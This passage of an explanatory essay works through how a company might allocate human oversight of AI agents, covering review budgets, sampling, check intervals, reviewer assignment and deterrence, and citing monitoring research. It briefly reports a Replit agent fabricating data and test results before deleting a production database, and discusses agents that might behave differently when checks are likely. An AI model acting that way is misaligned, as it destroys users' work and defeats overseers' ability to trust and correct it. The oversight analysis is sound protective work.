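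### What a focus on high stakes misses

Once actions are ranked, checking only the top class is a good start. This seems manageable, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its February study were irreversible. But the policy can miss harm in several ways.

Small losses add up. At the wholesaler, the routine and middling actions have a combined expected loss of $1,980 a day, or $495,000 over 250 working days. Agents also repeat their mistakes, so one misunderstanding about foreign currency can affect hundreds of invoices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small-scale example, in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version lost more than $1,000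 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*.

A cumulative limit can catch small actions that add up to a large loss. The wholesaler might let its agents grant credits of up to $50 without asking, but hold all further credits for approval once the week's total reaches $500. The limit should cover all the agents together, or ten agents could each stay just below it. It should also count payments to the same recipient as one, or an agent could split a large payment into small ones that nobody reviews. *POLAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to reversibility by adding up the unrecoverable loss across a sequence of steps, as well as checking for any single step that nobody can undo.

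Several harmless-looking steps can also combine into a serious loss. Suppose an agent acts on a forged letter and updates a supplier's bank details, which counts as a routine correction to the accounts. A week later it prepares that supplier's usual payment. The overseer reviews this high-stakes action carefully, but she checks the account number against the company's records, which already contain the forged details, so she finds a match and approves the payment.

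Waghmare and Sufi compared three rules for stopping an agent's actions by replaying recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that stopped only high-severity actions would have caught nine of these attacks, and a rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have caught 18. A third rule, which also tracked whether the agent had read data before contacting the outside world, would have caught all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the high-severity rule would have interrupted the agent 1,087 times, the read/write rule 1,895 times, and the third rule 1,904 times. The 11 attacks that the third rule caught and the read/write rule missed all depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out.

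A company can reduce this problem by reviewing the whole record of some tasks. *TRACE* (2026) notes that the evidence of danger is often spread across the user's instructions, the tools' output, and the agent's plans and actions. Judging a whole record also seems easier than finding the faulty step. On *HINTBench*, whose records average 24 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling risky records from safe ones, but only 46 at locating the risky steps and naming the broad type of failure. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

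Whole-task review usually happens after the work is finished, which is too late to stop a payment. *AgentDoG2* (2026) distinguishes judging a completed record from judging each action before it runs, with the earlier steps in view. The overseer can judge high-stakes actions the second way if the approval screen includes the relevant history. If the screen had shown "bank details changed six days ago, on the basis of an email", she would have known what to check.

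Some actions are in the wrong class, and an overseer who never looks at the low class won't find the ones misplaced there. In an illustrative snapshot of coding agents at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what an agent can reach. The automated reviewer never saw those actions, so their safety depended on the sandbox's boundary being in the right place. Labels can be wrong for mundane reasons. While checking Waghmare and Sufi's classes, an AI assistant rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file. In the same exercise, the human reviewer approved a higher class than the original for 67 of 148 tools and a lower one for only six. He was one of the two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches, so this is weak evidence of how often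 such labels are wrong, but it suggests that they tend to be too low.

Random samples from the low class can reveal these errors. If the wholesaler's software picks 20 routine actions a day, checking them takes 20 minutes. The overseer should mainly check whether each action is in the right class, because at a 0.1% rate of harm the sample would include a harmful action only about once in 50 days. If all 600 actions she checks over 30 days are in the right class, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of routine actions are misclassified, assuming she would have recognised any that were. Even 0.5% would mean four or five a day, and if those were high-stakes actions, the company would have about 50% more high-stakes actions than it thought. When she finds a misclassified action, she should reclassify every action of that type and check the earlier ones in the log.

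## Dividing a fixed amount of attention

The wholesaler's overseer has 240 minutes a day, and reviewing everything would take 1,380. The simplest economic model of her problem assumes a *fixed budget*: the number of minutes doesn't change, and every minute is as good as any other. It also assumes that any action she doesn't review goes ahead. She then wants to spend her minutes where they prevent the most loss. Because some reviews take longer than others, she should compare actions by what a minute of review prevents:

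loss prevented per minute = catch rate × expected loss ÷ review time

She starts with the actions that score highest and works down the list until her time runs out. No other plan does better. Suppose she plans to review three actions with middling scores and leave a high-stakes payment unchecked. Dropping the three reviews gives up $48 of prevented loss but frees 12 minutes, enough to review the payment and prevent an $800 loss. A swap like this improves any plan that passes over a higher-scoring action for lower-scoring ones, which a plan that follows the ranking never does.

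| | High-stakes | Middling | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented by one review | $800 | $16 | $0.16 |
| Time for one review | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Loss prevented per minute | $66.67 | $4 | $0.16 |
| Reviewed in 240 minutes | 10 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 0 of 900 |
| Expected loss that remains | $2,000 | $1,320 | $180 |

Reviewing the ten high-stakes actions takes 120 minutes, and the other 120 minutes cover 30 middling actions. This reduces the expected loss from $11,980 a day to $3,500. If she spread the same time evenly, reviewing about 17% of each class, the loss would fall only to about $10,313. Reviewing actions in the order they arrive would do no better on average, because it would also cover about the same share of each class.

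More than half of the remaining loss comes from high-stakes actions that she reviews and wrongly approves. Raising her catch rate on the ten high-stakes actions from 80% to 90% would save another $1,000 a day, while spending 120 more minutes on middling actions would save $480.

### What one more minute is worth

The *shadow price of attention* is the loss that one more minute of attention would prevent. With 240 minutes it is $4, because she would spend any extra time on the 60 middling actions she can't get to now. The shadow price falls in steps as the budget grows. It is $66.67 below 120 minutes, $4 between 120 and 480 minutes, and $0.16 from there to 1,380 minutes, when nothing is left to review.

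Knowing the price, $4 a minute, saves her from redoing the whole plan whenever something new comes up. A six-minute check on a new type of action is worth adding if it prevents more than $24 in losses. The company pays $1.50 for a minute of her time, so it would gain from buying more, at least if the extra minutes were as productive as the ones she already works.

Errors in the company's estimates affect the ranking less than the prices. A minute on high-stakes actions prevents almost 17 times as much harm as a minute on middling ones, so the company could misestimate either class by a factor of ten and still rank them correctly. If the catch rate were 13.6% for every class, the order would stay the same, but the shadow price would fall to $0.68, less than her time costs. The order can change when she is much worse at judging one class than another, as with payments based on forged bank letters.

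### Where the rule breaks down

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same rule for checking a language model's answers. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by the impact of the error, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested the rule on 720 answers, half of which contained planted errors, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone sent the reviewer almost as many wrong answers as their rule did, but the available evidence could correct only about 43 of them, compared with about 102 under their rule.

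The gain had drawbacks. Their rule never selected for review the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, which are hard to correct. It also left more error unreviewed when errors were weighted by severity. An overseer can often block an action that she doesn't know how to repair, so for her the catch rate is a better multiplier than ease of correction.

Park and colleagues also point out that ranking reviews by value per minute is only a shortcut when reviews differ in length and each must be finished to count. Suppose the overseer has 12 minutes left. One action takes four minutes to review, and reviewing it would prevent a $300 loss, or $75 a minute. A payment takes all 12 minutes and would prevent an $800 loss, or $66.67 a minute. The ranking puts the short review first, which leaves too little time for the payment, so the overseer prevents a $300 loss instead of an $800 one.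 Finding the best set exactly is the *knapsack problem*, named after packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. The shortcut never loses more than the value of the first review that doesn't fit, so the loss rarely matters when there are dozens of short reviews.

More seriously, the rule adds up losses as if each action stood alone. Suppose a forged letter leads to a change of bank details on Monday and a payment on Friday, and stopping either would prevent the loss. If each review has an independent 80% chance of catching the forgery, together they have a 96% chance. With an expected loss of $1,000, the first review prevents $800 and the second only another $160. Links between actions can also make a review more valuable, because catching a repeated mistake once may expose all the other cases.

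The rule ignores the value lost when reviewers block harmless actions. Suppose the overseer wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless actions she reviews. A harmless high-stakes action is worth $400, so each review would lose about $20 of useful work while preventing $800 of losses. Reviewing a middling action would lose about $1.50 of work and prevent about $16 of losses. But reviewing a routine action would lose 25 cents of work to prevent 16 cents of losses, leaving the company worse off even if the overseer's time were free.

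Real reviewers also work less well as they tire, as the reviewer in Turan's simulation does. And the calculation starts from error rates that, in practice, the company has to find out for itself.

### Learning the error rates while reviewing

A company that has just deployed an agent doesn't know that 1% of the agent's middling actions are harmful. It has to learn this from the same reviews it relies on to prevent harm. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a related problem. A firm uses AI to predict how people will answer each question in a survey, and can afford a limited number of human answers to correct the predictions. It wants an accurate average for every question, but doesn't know in advance which questions the AI predicts badly.

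They define a question's *difficulty* as the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. The variance of the estimated average is this difficulty divided by the number of human answers. If the firm knew the difficulties, its best plan would follow a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

number of human answers is proportional to √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per answer)

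In the survey, each further answer to the same question adds less than the one before, so the best plan spreads the budget over all the questions. A question four times as difficult gets twice as many answers. By contrast, an overseer following the ranking finishes one class of actions before starting the next, because reviewing the tenth payment prevents as much harm as reviewing the first.

Ye and colleagues' algorithm, TRD-UCB, approaches this plan without knowing the difficulties:

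1. Collect a few human answers to every question (three in the experiments), and pair each with the AI's prediction for the same person.
2. For each question, work out how much weight the predictions deserve, from zero to one, and calculate the variance left over. This is the estimated difficulty.
3. Add a margin for uncertainty, which is wide when a question has few answers and narrows as it gets more.
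4. Multiply this raised estimate by the question's importance, then divide by the cost of an answer and by the square of the number of answers so far. The result approximates how much one more answer would improve the estimates per dollar.
5. Collect the next answer for the question with the highest score, update the estimates, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The second half of the algorithm's name stands for "upper confidence bound" and comes from this margin. Without the margin, the algorithm could neglect a question that looked easy only because its first three answers happened to agree.

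Ye and colleagues prove that the expected error of TRD-UCB's plan exceeds that of the ideal plan by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as ln(B)/B², where B is the budget. The ideal plan's own error shrinks only as 1/B, so the extra error from starting without knowledge becomes small by comparison as the budget grows. The proof assumes that answers stay within fixed limits and that every question has some variance left over, and it applies only to sufficiently large budgets. It covers a version of TRD-UCB with a theoretical margin, but the experiments used a scaled-down margin.

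In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 answers, TRD-UCB came within 3.4% of the ideal plan on the quantity it minimises, compared with 36.4% for an even split. The gains were much smaller on a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people. TRD-UCB matched the accuracy of an even split with at most 4.5% fewer answers, and the even split was more accurate when the total was below about 1,650 answers. The weaker results came mainly from questions with only two possible answers. When the early answers to one of these were mostly the same by chance, its estimated difficulty dropped, and the algorithm collected few more answers while the average was still wrong.

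Whether an agent's action is harmful is also a yes-or-no question, and the answer is nearly always no. If the overseer began with three reviews in each class, she would almost certainly find no harmful actions. To have an even chance of finding one, she would need to review 35 high-stakes actions, 69 middling ones or 693 routine ones.

TRD-UCB also aims at accurate averages, which requires spreading effort more widely than searching for high-impact failures does. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) search for high-impact failures. They replayed 824 recorded trials of a customer-service agent in 70 airline scenarios, each with an impact score from 1 for a simple lookup to 5 for something irreversible. Their method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score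 and runs the scenario with the highest result. A scenario with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest result and gets another trial.

Dividing 50 trials evenly among the scenarios found 25% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found. Mostly following the observed failure rates found 66.5%, and multiplying those rates by impact raised this to 82%. The best version of the full method, which also used evidence from similar scenarios, reached 86%. Most of the improvement came from retesting what had already failed and accounting for impact. But these were tests of an agent before deployment, and at least a quarter of the trials failed. If harmful actions occur at a rate of 0.2%, an overseer would have far fewer failures to learn from and would have to rely more on her estimate of the stakes.

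### Why classes that look safe need some review

The overseer's ranking gives routine actions no time at all. If their rate of harm rose tenfold, her reviews would never reveal it.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) explain how such a blind spot can sustain itself. In their model, a system either accepts a language model's answer or passes the question to a human expert, and it learns whether the answer was right only if the expert reviews it. If the system overestimates the accuracy of one kind of answer, it stops sending that kind to the expert and so loses the evidence that would correct the mistake. Underestimating accuracy does less lasting damage, because the expert continues to review those answers.

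Their algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore starts by assuming that every kind of answer is always wrong, and raises its estimates of accuracy only as far as the completed reviews support with high confidence. It passes a question to the expert if the expected harm from an error, on that pessimistic estimate, outweighs the burden of the review, including the delay to everything behind it in the queue.

This much caution takes a lot of review time when harm is rare. A harmful routine action costs the wholesaler $200, and a minute of review is worth $4 elsewhere. The algorithm would let routine actions proceed without review once it could rule out a rate of harm above 2%. With 50,000 actions to plan for, ruling that out would take about 650 reviews without a single harmful action, or almost three days of the overseer's time. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right, but a reviewer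 who misses most harmful actions would make a dangerous class of actions look safe.

A small permanent sample is cheaper. The overseer checks 20 routine actions a day for misclassification, which takes as long as five middling reviews and adds about $77 a day to the expected loss. If 0.5% of routine actions were actually high-stakes, letting them through unchecked would add about $4,500 a day. The overseer would find one after ten days on average, at a total cost of less than $800 for the checks.

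### Allocating by competence

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, bases the allocation on how competent an agent is at each kind of task. Competence, written σ, is the share of tasks that the agent gets right before anyone corrects its work, since corrected results would make it look better than it is. The formula gives α, the share of each kind of task that the agent should handle under oversight:

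α = k × σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

The organisation can set a ceiling on α for each kind of task. The constant k is the same for every kind of task and is just large enough for the agent to deliver the required amount of correct work.

The formula comes from minimising a total cost, the sum of α² ÷ √(σ(1 − σ)) over all kinds of task. Because α is squared, each additional unit of one kind of work adds more to the total than the last, so the solution spreads work across the kinds. Azevedo notes that minimising a linear cost would instead mean selecting tasks by a ratio, much as the overseer's ranking does.

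The amount of governed work peaks when the agent is right 75% of the time. It falls to 77% of that peak when the agent is right half the time, 30% when it is right 99% of the time, and 10% when it is right 99.9% of the time. Azevedo's explanation is that review achieves little when most of the output needs redoing, and rarely finds errors when the agent is almost always right.

The formula doesn't account for what an error costs. Suppose an agent gets 75% of product descriptions right, and a bad one costs $10 to fix. It gets 99.9% of payments right, but a bad one loses $50,000. The expected loss is $2.50 for a description and $50 for a payment, yet the formula assigns ten times as much governed work to the descriptions.

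This mismatch is likely to be common, because a sensible company lets agents handle high-stakes work only if they rarely get it wrong. The formula is safer for comparing tasks with similar stakes, where the number of errors is a fair measure of harm. Azevedo accounts for each task's value only in an optional condition that prevents the system from delegating just the easy work, and a task's value can be very different from the loss if it goes wrong. The evidence is also thin, because Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations built on its own assumptions, with a fixed catch rate and no comparison with strong alternatives.

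A simpler result in the same paper is more useful to the overseer. To reach a target share of correct output, the share she must review is at least:

(target − σ) ÷ ((1 − σ) × catch rate)

The wholesaler's high-stakes actions are harmless 98% of the time, and a careful review catches 80% of the rest. If the company wants 99.9% of these actions to be harmless, the formula says she would have to review 119% of them. Reviewing every action would reach only 99.6%, so the company needs better agents or better checks, however it divides her time.

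### Dividing the work among several reviewers

With more than one reviewer, the company also has to decide who reviews what. Suppose the wholesaler has two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each with time for one more payment. Ana catches 90% of problems with domestic payments and 80% with foreign ones. Ben catches 85% and 30%. One payment of each kind comes in, each with an expected loss of $1,000. If the domestic payment arrives first and the software gives it to the better reviewer, Ana takes it and Ben gets the foreign one. They prevent $1,200 of expected loss. If they swapped payments, they would prevent $1,650.

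*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that avoids this mistake by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model uses past decisions to predict how likely each reviewer is to judge the case correctly, and it needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case. A solver then searches for the assignment with the best overall chance of correct decisions, without giving any reviewer more cases than they can take.

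Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts and six combinations of workload and error costs. It cut the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. In one of the six scenarios, it did no better than assigning cases at random, because the model of the analysts was worse than random at ranking how likely they were to be right, so the solver had little useful information for assigning cases. The test set different costs for rejecting an honest applicant and accepting a fraudster, but treated all frauds as equally costly. A company whose payments range from $500 to $50,000 would also have to account for the size of each loss.

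Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best assignment gives each task to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a shadow price for that person's capacity. Ana is more accurate than Ben by 5 percentage points on domestic payments and by 50 on foreign ones. If her shadow price is between 5 and 50 points higher than his, she gets the foreign payment and he gets the domestic one. Multiplying accuracy by the loss at stake would extend this to payments of different sizes.

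In Wu and colleagues' method, the penalty for assigning work to a reviewer rises when that person receives more than their intended share and falls when they receive less. The method also updates its estimates of each reviewer's accuracy as results come in. DeCCaF learns from a fixed set of past decisions, so its estimates go out of date if a reviewer improves or starts to rush.

Assigning cases by skill can also distort the reviewers' records, because the best reviewers get the hardest cases and appear to make more mistakes. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each reviewer some cases at random. This allows a fair comparison between reviewers and supplies fresh data for retraining the system.

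## How often to look at an agent that does not ask

So far, the overseer has dealt with actions that reach her one by one, but many agents run for hours without requesting approval. Their default is to proceed, so an overseer finds out that one has gone wrong only by looking. Suppose the wholesaler also has agents that update the prices in its online shop, and a second overseer, whose time also costs $1.50 a minute, is responsible for them. Now and then an agent develops a fault. For example, it might start reading a supplier's prices in the wrong currency and sell goods too cheaply until she notices. She has to choose how long to wait between looks.

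### The square-root rule

Let k be the cost of one look, f the number of faults that begin per hour, and d the loss per hour while a fault goes unnoticed. If she looks every T hours, looking costs k/T an hour. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two looks, so on average it runs for half the interval and costs d × T/2. Together:

hourly cost ≈ k/T + f × d × T/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of looking and increases the loss from faults. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

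best T = √(2k ÷ (f × d))

Suppose a look takes four minutes and so costs $6, an agent develops a fault once in 100 hours (f = 0.01), and an unnoticed fault costs $300 an hour. The best interval between looks is √(12 ÷ 3), or two hours. Looking then costs $3 an hour, and unnoticed faults cost another $3. If an unnoticed fault cost four times as much, $1,200 an hour, the best interval would be one hour, so looks would be only twice as frequent.

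The rule works well even with rough estimates. Looking every hour, or every four hours, would cost $7.50 an hour instead of $6. The company could therefore be wrong about f × d by a factor of four and pay only 25% more than necessary.

Long gaps are much more expensive, because the expected loss in a gap grows with the square of its length. If the overseer leaves an agent running from five in the afternoon until nine the next morning, the expected loss is about $384. Splitting those 16 hours into eight two-hour gaps would reduce the expected loss to $48, plus $48 for the looks.

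Only the fixed work of each check belongs in k, such as opening the agent's window and remembering what it is supposed to be doing. It is easy to overestimate k by including the time she spends reading the log. An hour of log takes the same time to read however often she checks, so reading time doesn't affect the best interval.

Engineers studied this question long before AI agents existed. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between samples, if he resets the controls after each one using the best information he has. The procedure uses *preposterior analysis*, which means working out, before gathering a piece of information, how much it would improve one's decisions on average. The square-root rule is a simple case of this reasoning, in which the supervisor uses each look only to decide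 whether to stop the agent and fix it.

People don't naturally follow such rules. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) reports an experiment in which people had to predict a randomly varying signal and pay for each sample. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when the best strategy called for them. By contrast, some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed didn't watch closely and relied on cues such as an unusually long run or an unusual number of conversation turns. Those cues can reveal a stuck agent, but they may miss one that sells goods at the wrong price, because it may run at its normal speed.

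### Where the rule fails

The approximation assumes that faults are rare compared with looks. If an agent developed a fault once an hour on average and the overseer looked every two hours, the formula would put its faulty time at the full two hours. The true average is about 1.14 hours, because a second fault adds no faulty time while the first is still running.

It also assumes that she finds the fault whenever she looks. If she has an independent chance c of finding it each time, the 1/2 in the formula becomes 1/c − 1/2. The best interval for the price agents falls from two hours to about an hour and 38 minutes if she catches 80% of faults, and to one hour if she catches 40%. But the chances may not be independent. If she doesn't understand what she is seeing, she will probably miss the same fault every time, and looking more often won't help.

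The rule fails when the harm is immediate and irreversible. Suppose the fault is a single $50,000 payment to a fraudster that goes through within a second. The expected loss is the same however often someone looks, so the cheapest plan would be never to look. Only prior approval or a limit on what the agent can pay would prevent the loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where the evidence shows that intervention can still change the outcome.

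When a fault mainly wastes work, it makes more sense to space checks by steps than by hours. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled an agent whose first mistake makes every later step wrong. A user who finds a wrong result goes back to the last step she verified, inspects the following steps one at a time, corrects the first error and waits while the agent redoes the rest. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. Because steps differ in reliability, the checkpoints need not be evenly spaced. In a five-step example, a user who has verified the first step should check again after the second, third and fifth steps.

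Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that were filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. People finished 13.54% faster on average with intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The agents' speed and errors were fixed in advance, so the size of the gain applies only to agents like these. The model also accounts only for time, so a wrong payment would count as no more than a step to redo.

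### Sharing looks among several agents

Suppose the second overseer has 12 agents like the one above and four with stakes four times as high. Looking at each one as often as the rule recommends would take her 40 minutes an hour. If she has only 20 minutes, her best plan is to double the time between looks for every agent.

| | 12 ordinary agents | 4 agents with fourfold stakes | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
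| Best interval | 2 hours | 1 hour | |
| Looking time per hour | 24 minutes | 16 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Loss from unnoticed faults per hour | $36 | $24 | $60 |
| Interval with half the time | 4 hours | 2 hours | |
| Looking time per hour | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Loss from unnoticed faults per hour | $72 | $48 | $120 |

The best interval grows with the square root of the price of attention, so doubling every interval implies a price four times as high. The shadow price of a minute therefore rises from $1.50, the cost of her time, to $6. With looks, the price falls slightly with each extra minute, whereas with reviews it falls in steps.

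The $6 is also more than the $4 of losses the first overseer prevents with each of her last minutes, which she spends reviewing middling actions. The company would gain if she spent some of those minutes on looks instead. If she is equally good at both jobs, she should keep shifting time until the looks get about 24.5 minutes an hour, when another minute on either job would prevent $4 of losses.

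Fixed intervals work as long as the agents stay much the same. When their condition changes, the overseer has to keep deciding which one to look at next. Mathematicians call this a *restless bandit* problem. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and "restless" means that the machines keep changing even when nobody is playing them. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so calculating the best plan exactly soon becomes impractical.

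Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. It considers each system separately and supposes there is a penalty for attending to it. The *Whittle index* of the system's current state is the penalty at which attending to it and leaving it alone are equally good. The overseer calculates the index for each system and attends to those with the highest values.

For the price agents, the square-root rule gives the index directly. A two-hour interval is best when a look costs $6, so an ordinary agent that nobody has seen for two hours has an index of $6. In general, after t hours:

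index = f × d × t²/2

An ordinary agent that she last saw two and a half hours ago has an index of about $9.40. An agent with fourfold stakes that she saw an hour and a half ago has an index of $13.50, so she should look at that one first, despite the shorter wait. If she has 20 minutes an hour and always picks the agent with the highest index, she will look at ordinary agents roughly every four hours and those with fourfold stakes roughly every two, as in the table.

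The method requires *indexability*, which means that as the charge rises, the set of states in which it is best to leave a system alone never shrinks. If a higher charge could make attention worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before, no single number could represent that state's priority.

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, used the index to allocate human operators across a fleet of robots, such as delivery robots in a city. A robot may complete its next task, keep trying, or get stuck, for example in a pothole, until an operator takes over. They found conditions for indexability that one can check for each robot separately. In their simulations, the index performed nearly as well as the best possible plan and better than a purely reactive rule and rules that look one or two steps ahead.

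Their software continuously tracks which robots are stuck, whereas an overseer of silent agents has to rely on the probability that something is wrong. The index also only approximates the best plan. Wang and colleagues prove that when agents' questions wait for the same person, no ranking based on scores calculated separately for each agent is optimal.

### Looking more often after something goes wrong

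Some runs go worse than others, so a constant fault rate is only a convenient assumption. In *Cadence* (2026), a language model inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it guidance. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, it succeeded 23.87% of the time when inspected every three steps, but only 14.19% when inspected every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, less frequent inspection gave better results. The guidance may have disrupted some runs that were going well. A person who only looked wouldn't cause that problem.

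The researchers knew which tasks the agent would struggle with because they had already run it on them. An overseer needs a sign she can see while the agent is working, and a recent mistake is an obvious candidate. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) recall in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that a Replit coding agent fabricated data and test results before it deleted a production database in July 2025.

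They describe such runs with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents for a while:

current rate = baseline rate + the fading contributions of past incidents

Suppose one mistake raises a price agent's fault rate from 0.01 to 0.04 an hour. If the higher rate lasted, the best interval between looks would drop from two hours to one. As the rate falls back, the overseer can gradually return to looking every two hours.

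Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier incidents help predict later ones by comparing models given an agent's history with otherwise matching models that weren't. One dataset came from coding agents working on GitHub, and its incidents included incorrect claims about a project and invalid actions. In one session, the agent tried to open a script at the wrong address, though it had already found the right one. It later reported that a login step was missing, though it had inspected the file that contained it. The researchers tested the models on 78 sessions set aside for this purpose, which contained 52 incidents.

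Knowing the history improved the predictions. The models' score for the timing of incidents, which is higher when they assign more probability to what happened, rose by 10.0 natural-log units (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). Spread over 52 incidents, this is roughly equivalent to assigning each one a 21% higher probability. History also helped in the second dataset, which contained 9,017 decisions by agents with competing goals and constraints, including 270 failures.

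This is reasonable evidence that incidents cluster, but the effect looks modest, and it doesn't establish that one mistake causes the next, since a difficult task can produce several mistakes independently. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The labels were provisional, the researchers had tried other versions of the model before choosing this one, and the intervals don't account for either source of uncertainty. Deciding when to look only requires predicting mistakes, though, so a difficult task deserves more looks whether or not one of its mistakes causes another.

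The rest of the paper is about when a human should take over from the AI. In the model, either the AI works on a project autonomously, or a human directs the project with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. Human control costs more and each handover has a fee, but checking weakens the effect of past incidents on future ones. Hawkes-PPO, a learning algorithm that tracks past incidents and gives older ones less weight, determines how urgently to switch.

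In simulations that began with the AI in control, this policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. In those that began with the human in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. How much human control was worthwhile depended heavily on how strongly incidents led to more incidents. When the project began under the AI, the human was in control 0.9% of the time at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the human's share of the time fell from 76.0% to 13.7%.

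These results come from an invented environment, so they show how the considerations interact, but not how much control a real overseer should take. The most important assumption is that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, whereas the overseer of a silent agent learns of most incidents only by looking. If she hasn't looked since this morning, hearing of no incidents this afternoon is no reason to give the agent more freedom. The model also doesn't cover emergencies, because a critical incident requires a stop button that works immediately, and the supervisor in the model controls only how likely a handover is in the next moment.

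### Regular or random looks

If the timing of faults doesn't depend on when the overseer looks, a regular schedule is best. When the overseer looks every two hours, a fault runs for one hour on average. If the overseer instead looked at random moments, with the same chance at every instant and still two hours apart on average, a fault would run for two hours on average, because faults are more likely to begin in the long gaps. The loss would double from $3 to $6 an hour.

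Random checks have the advantage that a person can't behave well just for the inspector's visit. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality depends partly on its effort. The regulator does best to inspect at fixed times if it mainly wants information, and at random, with the same chance at every moment, if it mainly wants the firm to try harder. If it wants both, the best policy is to leave the firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection, then either inspect it at once or start inspecting at random. The paper's examples are restaurant hygiene checks, which are typically random, and aircraft inspections, which follow a schedule.

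Scheduled inspections can also work when the inspected party reports its own failures. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector gets the most compliance by inspecting regularly and pausing inspections while that party is reporting a problem.

How often must random checks come to deter someone? Suppose a violation is worth g to the violator if nobody checks, and brings a penalty of F, with no gain, if somebody does. With a probability p of a check, the violation is worth (1 − p) × g − p × F on average. This is zero or less when:

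p ≥ g ÷ (g + F)

If the gain from a violation is 1 and the penalty is 9, checking 10% of the time is enough to deter it. If the penalty were 99, checking 1% of the time would be enough, so a higher penalty can substitute for more frequent checks. These figures assume that a check always reveals the violation. If it doesn't, the required probability has to be divided by the catch rate. With a penalty of 9, an inspector whose checks catch 40% of violations would need to check 25% of the time.

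Checks deter only if they are likely enough, so spreading them evenly can waste them. Suppose a company has 100 contractors and can check five a month, and a contractor will comply if the chance of a check is 10% but not if it is 5%. If the company spreads its checks across all 100, each faces a 5% chance and none complies. If it tells 50 of them that it will check only in their group, each of those faces a 10% chance, and all 50 comply. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2004) shows that focusing on a subgroup can be worthwhile even if its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) applies the same logic to speeding. When police are few, it is better to tell drivers where the police are, so that at least nobody speeds there. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high compared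 with the benefit of speeding, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere.

An enforcer can also concentrate checks in particular periods. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) presents a model in which random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy. Traffic data from the Belgian police support some of the model's implications.

### Whether deterrence carries over to AI agents

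Deterrence theory and the square-root rule can imply opposite policies for the overseer of 16 price agents. If the agents respond to the chance of a check, she might do well to concentrate her checks on a few of them. If they don't, ignoring the others leaves their faults uncorrected, and the loss grows with the square of the delay.

Penalties can't deter most faults, because the agent doesn't commit them for gain. An agent that misreads a currency, for example, wouldn't read more carefully to avoid a penalty. Even when an agent breaks a rule in pursuit of its goal, it isn't clear what F would be. A company can shut the agent down, withdraw its permissions or retrain the model, but whether any of these counts as a loss for the agent depends on what its training has led it to pursue. To be deterred, the agent would also need some idea of how likely a check is.

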